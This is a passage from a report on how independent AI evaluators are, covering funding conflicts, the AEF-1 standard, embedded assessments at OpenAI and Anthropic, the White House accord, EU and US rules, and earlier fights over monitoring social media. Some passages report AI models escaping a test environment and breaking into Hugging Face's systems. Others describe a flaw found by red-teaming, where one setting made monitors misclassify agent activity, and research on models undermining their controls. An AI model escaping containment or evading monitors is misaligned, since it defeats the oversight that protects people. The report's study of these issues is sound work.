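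| Source of influence | How it could soften a finding | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The company can hire someone else next time | Refusing fees, or having someone else choose the evaluator |
| Donors with a stake in the company | A damaging report could cost the donor money | Refusing such gifts, or disclosing them |
| Free credits | The company can decline to renew them | Paying the normal price |
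| Staff moving between jobs | A tester may not want to offend a future employer or old colleagues | Disclosure, and keeping the person off that evaluation |
| Editorial review | The company can remove evidence before publication | Narrow limits on what it may remove |
| Future access | The company can leave a critic out of the next round | Having someone else decide who gets access |

A company's choice of which evaluators to invite back can make the pool more lenient, even if every evaluator is honest and nobody is bribed. Suppose a company works with ten evaluators, five strict and five lenient, and each year it invites back 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones. After three years it would have, on average, about 3.6 lenient evaluators and 1.1 strict ones. The lenient share would have risen from half to 77%, although nobody had changed a finding.

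### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, original mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved.

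In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the organization's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch said it was preparing a set of 50, and that OpenAI would see the questions for these but not the solutions. It also said it would tell future contributors more clearly from the start who was paying and who would have access.

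When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the company may have used more computing power in December and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the December score came from a test that OpenAI had paid for, owned and largely seen, and most readers didn't know this for the first few weeks.

### What AEF-1 requires

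AEF-1 is an attempt to set common rules for such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, as Transluce's *Governance* records. The other founding members included METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). AEF-1's conditions apply to one evaluation at a time:

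- **Access and resources.** The evaluator can at least send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can see its internals. It has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Control.** The company whose system is being tested has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2).
- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy (2.3) and clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4).
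- **Autonomy.** The evaluator decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator publishes enough about its methods and results for readers to interpret them, except for sensitive information.

AEF-1 doesn't ban payment by the tested company. SecureBio, which tests models for biosecurity risks, follows the standard and sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it never accepts funding that depends on the result. It shows companies its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

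The AEF-1 standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. This makes omissions easier to spot, but evaluators fill it in themselves. People who now work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio also helped write the standard, so the evaluators largely wrote their own rules. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in rules they can meet.

### Transluce and METR

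Transluce accepts donations from people who work at AI companies and publishes the share of its revenue they provide. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These donations were unrestricted, so the donors couldn't tie them to a particular project. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, and by November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations, although its policy allows them.

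The conflict can matter even if no donor complains, because Transluce's managers know it would lose nearly a third of its revenue if the Anthropic employees stopped giving. The conflict can also favour harsh evaluations. When Transluce tests an OpenAI model, it has more than five times as much funding from employees of a major competitor as from OpenAI's own employees. To address this, its policy requires each report to disclose funding from the tested developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either.

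The 38% may understate how much of Transluce's money is linked to AI companies. The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares a month before donating wouldn't be included, nor would an outside investor.

Transluce also keeps people off evaluations of any developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, including through a spouse, partner or dependant. Staff must report other potential conflicts, which Transluce may handle with extra scrutiny. It accepts free credits but discloses them in any research that uses them.

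METR has stricter rules about money. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models). But it uses access and what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies. That access is harder to replace than a donation, because only Anthropic, for example, can let METR study Anthropic's unreleased models.

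When METR assesses a company, it asks its staff to write down any conflict of interest in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This test is broad enough to cover a friendship or a job offer. However, METR's own staff judge how the outsider would react, and they may trust their colleagues more than a stranger would.

By contrast, Apollo Research generally asks the companies it works for to pay market rates, because it wants evaluation to become a normal, properly paid industry (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025).

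| Evaluator | Fees from tested companies | Other money or support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses them | Refuses donations from frontier company employees, accepts free tokens |
| Transluce | Allows them, with disclosure | Accepts employees' donations and free credits, with disclosure |
| SecureBio | Sometimes asks for its costs | Discloses funding in its public reports |
| Apollo Research | Usually asks for market rates | Refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from companies it evaluates |

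Apollo's fees make it clear who paid for the work, but they also make Apollo dependent on repeat business, which Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid with a pooled fund. METR can avoid this dependence only because it attracts large donations. A watchdog with four staff might not survive under METR's rules if its most willing donors worked in the AI industry.

### Editorial control at METR

In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

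METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table describing important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also had the right to say whether its findings depended on removed material. This disclosure is much better than silent editing, but readers still couldn't check METR's reasoning. METR said much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

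METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger that AI systems would automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company would probably prefer to keep such criticism private, so METR's dependence on access evidently didn't stop all criticism, though one published disagreement can't show whether METR softened anything else.

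### Bak-Coleman's critiques

Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, argued in November 2026 that the Forum's members weren't independent in any sense the public should accept. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

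Some donors who support evaluators have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies Good Ventures, also invested in Anthropic early on. METR's ban on employees' donations doesn't cover investors like these. Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Doing so removes most of the personal profit, but a charity that keeps the shares will have more to give away if the company does well.

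His evidence about people's careers is weaker. One of his main examples is Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy and ethics adviser who now runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. But Hedley also helped organise a 2025 open letter against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business, so having worked at a company doesn't reliably make someone favour it. Bak-Coleman says his argument is about the structure and how it looks to the public, not individuals' motives. That is fair, but it means his map of connections can't show that any particular finding was wrong.

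After the first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. His response, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), appeared on 3 December and examined the standard for gaps.

**Recent jobs and job offers.** AEF-1's checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. The truthful answer is "No" even for someone who left the company last month or is about to join it. Many scientific journals cover a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about the 48 months before they submit a paper.

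In one of Bak-Coleman's three examples, an evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". His source is METR's own disclosures, so METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. This shows a gap in the checklist, but not that METR hid anything. A stricter standard would probably have required the evaluator to leave the project or end the talks.

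The second is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in 2025, joined METR and was credited for work on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. METR's staff page confirms that Cunningham works there. Bak-Coleman says the report's checklist doesn't mention the OpenAI job. Under the *PNAS* rule, Cunningham would have had to disclose it until 2029.

The third is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and, according to Bak-Coleman, is listed among the contributors to its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that tested GPT-4o. Transluce automatically bars people from taking part only if they currently work for a developer or have a significant financial interest in one. Its broader requirement to report conflicts applies to employees, board members and supervised contractors, so an outside co-author might not have to report past consulting work.

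Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars control by the company that made the tested system, but doesn't mention that company's competitors. Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaking that section, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any stake Anthropic held in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a start-up that became an embedded evaluator at OpenAI in November 2026. Goodfire's announcement of its April 2025 funding round names Anthropic as an investor. But investing doesn't by itself give Anthropic control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public documents don't show whether it has any. The American heart associations he cites let a panel member with ties to a competitor discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

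In one hypothetical example, an evaluator named Andy gives his shares in a company to his sister before evaluating it. No specific question on the checklist would catch this. The charity funding Andy's work also belongs to an investor in the same company, and no question would reveal that either.

**Future access.** Andy also worries that a critical report would lose him his next invitation. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this, and he seems to be right, because a checklist for one evaluation doesn't affect whom the company invites to do the next. A body that assigned evaluators to companies, such as the clearinghouse the Federation of American Scientists proposed, would address the problem more directly.

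The best defence of AEF-1 is its general rule that evaluators disclose every potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. This arguably covers talks about a job, a sister's shares and a donor's investments, whether or not the checklist asks about them. But the rule depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, which people are bad at. A few more questions would easily close most of the gaps, including one covering the previous four years and one about donors' investments. Small evaluators might struggle to answer the question about donors, because they may have no way to find out what a donor owns.

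### The political attack

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

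In one case, METR investigated an incident between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lead outside investigator was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano had joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier companies. The timing would resolve the concern if nobody had been discussing the appointment during the investigation. AI companies and safety officials also said that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models.

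Ties to effective altruism raise a different worry from ties to companies. An evaluator convinced that AI may destroy humanity might exaggerate a danger, or focus too much on rare catastrophes and too little on chatbots that give bad medical advice. The remedy is a wider range of evaluators, because disclosure doesn't change what an evaluator believes.

The White House's preferred alternative was for the industry to find ways to police itself, which wouldn't have made testing more independent. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models, but they have an obvious interest in each other's failure.

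### Twelve African projects

Conflict-of-interest rules assume that the evaluator can run the test. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025 that involved African languages, institutions or users. They distinguished design authority (deciding what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs).

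Masakhane, a research community, designed the Uhura benchmark and used it to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But it reached the models through the companies' APIs and used free credits from OpenAI, and several of Uhura's authors were affiliated with a model provider. Adan and colleagues rated Uhura's independence as partial. They gave the same rating to IrokoBench, which relied on five short-term sources of credits, each of which required a separate application.

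Only two projects reached high independence, and each had both kinds of control. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to buy about 20 hours of processor time for a speech recognition study. SAfriSenti, a South African project, had no outside funding and used university hardware and some rented cloud computing. Money still limited Sunbird, and SAfriSenti depended on volunteers to label its data. Neither needed a company's permission to continue, but running a speech or language model on available hardware is a different task from monitoring a closed chatbot.

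Control over design alone did not bring more than partial independence in any of the twelve projects. Adan and colleagues point out that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve cases are also too few for a statistical conclusion. They are more useful for showing in detail how a group can choose the questions and still depend on others for everything that follows.

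Kenya's AI Safety Institute is the clearest example. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the UK, it wrote new tests of whether AI agents would help with fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled data in Kiswahili. However, the lead institutes ran Kenya's tests, and the scoring used their tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's team was best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. The records don't show whether Kenya chose this role.

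Lack of money doesn't fully explain the pattern. Canada also has no record of running models in any of the three joint exercises. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, yet no African institution designed the test or did the analysis.

Eight of the twelve projects were evaluations with an African evaluator, and none documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions for its African participants. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. The standard can help readers judge reports by well-connected evaluators, but it doesn't give less connected groups the access they need to do evaluations.

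### Is an uninvited watchdog freer?

A watchdog that pays for an ordinary account avoids several of these problems. It doesn't send the company a draft, so the company can't remove evidence. It has no invitation that the company could withdraw, and it doesn't need free credits if it can afford its own tests. An ordinary API account also seems to allow the open-ended queries that AEF-1 sets as its minimum for access, within the rate caps and usage policy.

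Buying access doesn't remove the other conflicts of interest. A watchdog's donor may own Anthropic shares, and its best programmer may be applying to OpenAI. Small watchdogs could publish a one-page policy at almost no cost, covering who funds them, who on the team has worked for an AI company in the past four years, and who has a financial interest in one. SpeechMap is a harder case because its developer is anonymous, and readers can't check the developer's history. They can still download the models' answers and grade them again.

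*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that using a company's API also means giving the company the test prompts in plain text. The company could in principle tune its model to them. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some test tasks entirely private and comparing the results with those from its other tasks. A small watchdog that uses only the company's API can't keep its tasks private in this way, but it can write new questions for each round.

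Evaluators can use technology to hide their test prompts from a company, but only with that company's help. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google couldn't see. The test relied on hardware attestation and an agreed procedure for checking code, and the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

A watchdog that works uninvited mainly misses what happens inside the company. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without its safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone defeated them. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report. A watchdog with an ordinary customer account gets neither, and can't see how the company's own staff use its models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that some large-scale risks can't be found through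 an API alone. A watchdog with only customer access couldn't have questioned whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, because the evidence was internal.

This loss matters little for questions about ordinary use, such as States United's. The watchdog can publish every transcript, whereas METR had to ask readers to trust its judgement about evidence they couldn't see. Watchdogs and evaluators with inside access can also partly check each other's work. If an evaluator reports that a company's safeguards against self-harm advice work well, a watchdog can test them on the public product the following week without asking the company or the evaluator.

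## Do new laws and company commitments help small watchdogs?

In autumn 2026, several AI companies promised outsiders much closer access to their work than customers get, and the White House persuaded six of them to hire outside auditors. Nearly all of this access goes to third-party evaluators that the companies choose. The most useful measure for a small watchdog is probably an older, less noticed part of the EU's Code of Practice, which covers models already on sale and protects testers who publish.

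### The September offers

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed their own incidents. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

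An ordinary customer could not have found the weaknesses behind these incidents, because they were in the companies' own test systems. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* credits the companies for reporting the incidents, but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release is also too late. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

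METR's work at Anthropic is good evidence for this argument. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the systems misclassify an agent's activity, so they were much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

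On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators on at least five conditions:

1. The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
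2. The company invites several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and the evaluator's funding doesn't depend on avoiding them.
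5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories describe embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, which they also want companies to expand. If a company met all five conditions and did no more, States United and SpeechMap would therefore get nothing from it.

### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

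On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

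Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that give OpenAI a lot of control. OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can publish which requests OpenAI refused and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

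Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. When an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have noticed a problem and don't want to raise it with a manager.

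Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI did this voluntarily but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

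The pilots seem to do fairly well on the Forum's condition about inviting several organisations, and Transluce can take concerns straight to the board's committee. But the pilots clearly fall short on access, and OpenAI's right to request redactions of non-public information is wider than the Forum's letter would allow.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to embedding in its title, and asks how to make sure the results are useful. METR and Redwood Research had this problem during an investigation at OpenAI in July and August. They spent six days in the company's offices studying the Hugging Face incident, but lacked some of the evidence they needed because they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which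 were often unreliable. Readers of a redacted report have even less evidence than the investigators.

Given this objection, readers should judge each report by what the evaluators could test and what they could publish. But the objection doesn't justify keeping evaluators out, because METR's discovery at Anthropic shows that access can produce evidence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses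 them, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved.

In early December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each should form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They are also due to start a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to measure a company against.

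President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays it, the arrangement that the clearinghouse and pooled-fund proposals were designed to avoid. The accord also may not bring in many new evaluators, since OpenAI presented its November pilots as a way of keeping its commitments, according to Mowshowitz.

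### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter focuses on what the Act calls systemic risks, particularly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

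Before release, a company that has signed must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

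The Code's section on monitoring after release suits watchdogs much better. The company should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. It should publish its criteria for judging applications. It shouldn't train on the evaluators' test data without permission, or use legal or technical means to retaliate against them for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators have to avoid harm, respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure procedure, under which the company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

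A watchdog that gets access this way wouldn't pay for the API, would have much less reason to fear that the company would close its account or sue it, and would have a right to publish within about six weeks. But the company still selects the evaluators, and the similar-model exception applies here too. The range of eligible subjects is also narrow. A study of whether a chatbot manipulates voters might qualify, but States United's question about official election websites probably wouldn't, because a wrong link isn't a systemic risk as the Code defines it.

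The Code calls for "appropriate" access for the formal evaluations without defining the term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches each to a phrase in the Code.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Phrase in the Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
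| AL1 | Inputs and outputs only, with minimal information about the model | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | A partial view of the model's internals, with substantial information | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | A full view of the internals and the ability to train the model further, with comprehensive information | "More innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

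The match is the team's own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. They treat time as a separate part of access, ranging from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A watchdog with an ordinary account seems to fall below AL1, because the team has a separate category for outsiders who can test only the product on sale. The team says these testers can't reliably measure dangerous capabilities, since safeguards may hide what the model can do and rate limits may keep samples too small. Both points are fair for testing whether a model could help build a weapon, but a watchdog that wants to know what a teenager would see in an app needs the safeguards on.

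### California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. It focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the same office, so a watchdog could do this without anyone's permission. The law's whistleblower protections are for developers' employees, so they wouldn't help an outside tester.

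California has come close to requiring audits. SB 1047 included annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, but it didn't pass that year. Illinois went further by including annual compliance audits in its SB 315.

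Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The proposals' prospects looked poor in the autumn. Duball reports that Trump opposed federal legislation and that the Speaker of the House called consensus "elusive".

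### How the measures compare

| Measure | Who chooses the evaluator? | Does it cover models after release? | Can the evaluator publish freely? | Could five people do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded pilots | OpenAI | Partly, since most of the work concerns training and internal use | No, OpenAI can request redactions | A short, narrow assessment only |
| White House accord | The company | Yes, the controls should cover deployment | Depends on the contract | Unlikely for a whole company |
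| EU Code, testing before release | The company, among qualified evaluators | Not mainly | Not where confidential information is involved | Perhaps, for one risk |
| EU Code, monitoring after release | The company, by published criteria | Yes | Yes, normally within 30 business days | Yes, if the company accepts them |
| California's SB 53 | The company, if it wants one | Only if the company arranges it | Depends on the contract | The law creates no such job, but anyone can report an incident |
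| Bills in Congress | Mostly the government | Varies, with the MONITOR Act aimed at approval before release | Probably depends on the regulator | Perhaps as a contractor |

Companies choose the evaluator under every measure already in effect, so they can leave out their critics. The EU Code's published criteria offer some protection, since a rejected applicant could check whether it meets them and complain to the EU's AI Office.

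A team of five would find it hard to staff a pilot like Apollo's, which takes six people for four months, or two person-years. At AlgorithmWatch's running costs of about €71,000 per employee, that comes to about €142,000, and specialists in AI safety usually cost more. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, so a watchdog on the same terms would have to raise the money for salaries elsewhere. METR's first pilot at Anthropic was far smaller, taking one person three weeks. That would cost about €4,100 at the same rate, and a five-person team could manage it if one of them had the right skills.

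The security demands may be easier to meet inside the company than outside. An evaluator working remotely has to protect the passwords and keys for an unreleased model, and a small charity is a tempting target for thieves. On site, the company can supply the laptops, a locked room and supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends background checks and confidentiality agreements, and suggests a waiting period before evaluators may work for a competitor. A watchdog that already struggles to match AI companies' pay would find it even harder to recruit on those terms.

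Confidentiality could also interfere with a watchdog's ordinary work. Suppose one of its five staff spends a month inside OpenAI, and the watchdog then publishes a damaging test of ChatGPT. OpenAI might claim that the idea for the test came from confidential information. The safest option is to keep that person off all work on OpenAI's products for a while, which leaves four people to do it.

Small teams could avoid some of this by joining a larger auditor for one part of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more kinds of expertise than one organisation has. For example, a watchdog that knows how chatbots fail in Kiswahili could write and grade that part of the audit while the larger partner handled the legal agreement and secure systems. The watchdog would need to keep the right to publish its own tests of the public product.

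### Models that watchdogs can't buy

Companies sometimes offer a new model only to selected customers at first, so a watchdog can't simply buy access. Limiting access can be reasonable, because attackers could misuse a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and early users can report problems before millions of people rely on the model. But the selected customers may already be using it in their own products while uninvited outsiders can't test it.

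The American government has started to influence who gets a model and when. Under a voluntary framework, it can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July after 19 days. A watchdog with quarterly tests of those models scheduled for late June would have had to postpone them or leave a gap in its record.

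The government's framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release is largely secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested records and sued to see it. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly". Outsiders therefore can't tell what the government tested, or whether a watchdog's test would repeat it.

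Companies could fix much of this by reserving a few places in each limited release for outside testers who have no other agreement with them. A watchdog could ask for such a place under the EU Code's rules on monitoring after release, but a company might reply that a limited trial doesn't count as putting the model on the market.

### Will auditors replace watchdogs?

Auditors and watchdogs will probably compete more for staff and funding than over what they test. Few organisations are qualified to do embedded assessments, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* expects some of them to move staff from other work to do them. New auditors will also want to hire people who already know how to test models, many of whom work at small nonprofits. Some foundations may decide that monitoring is now the companies' responsibility and fund other work instead. A company that gets a bad result from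 a watchdog could also cite its auditor's approval, even if the auditor never examined the behaviour the watchdog tested.

The new measures focus on catastrophic risks, internal use and company controls, and don't cover most of the subjects small watchdogs study. None would clearly lead to, for example, quarterly tests of chatbots' answers about voter registration.

Where the subjects do overlap, watchdogs can check auditors' findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine occasional deep reviews with continuous automated monitoring of, for example, API behaviour, and to treat a finding as expired once its assumptions no longer hold. A small watchdog can do this kind of monitoring cheaply. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a chatbot gave harmful advice in 2% of self-harm conversations. If a watchdog repeats the test in April with 400 conversations, it should expect about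 eight failures. Thirty would be far too many to blame on chance, so either the product has changed or the auditor tested it under different conditions.

This only works if the audit report names the model version, the settings and the kind of questions the auditor asked. The accord doesn't appear to require companies to publish any of that. A watchdog can still check whether the companies keep their public promises. On 1 January 2027, it can email each of the six companies that signed the accord and ask who its auditor is.

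## What happened to outside monitors of social media?

Researchers who monitored Facebook, Instagram and Twitter ran into many of these problems before chatbots became popular. They too used data that the companies could cut off. Some asked volunteers to share what appeared on their screens, some used data tools that the companies supplied, and some used software to copy data from the websites, which is called scraping. From 2021 the companies restricted all three methods, usually citing privacy or unauthorised scraping.

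### Volunteers who shared their feeds

In September 2020 a team at New York University (NYU) launched the Ad Observatory to study political advertising on Facebook. Facebook's public archive of political ads didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences, so the team asked people to install a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they were seeing each one. More than 6,500 people had volunteered by late October, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). The researchers reported flaws in Facebook's archive and misinformation in political ads, including ads that encouraged distrust of the election.

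On 16 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook told the team to stop because its terms prohibited bulk data collection. The researchers carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected data about people who hadn't installed it. He linked the decision to a privacy programme that Facebook ran under a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order. He also said the researchers had declined Facebook's offer of a more comprehensive data set.

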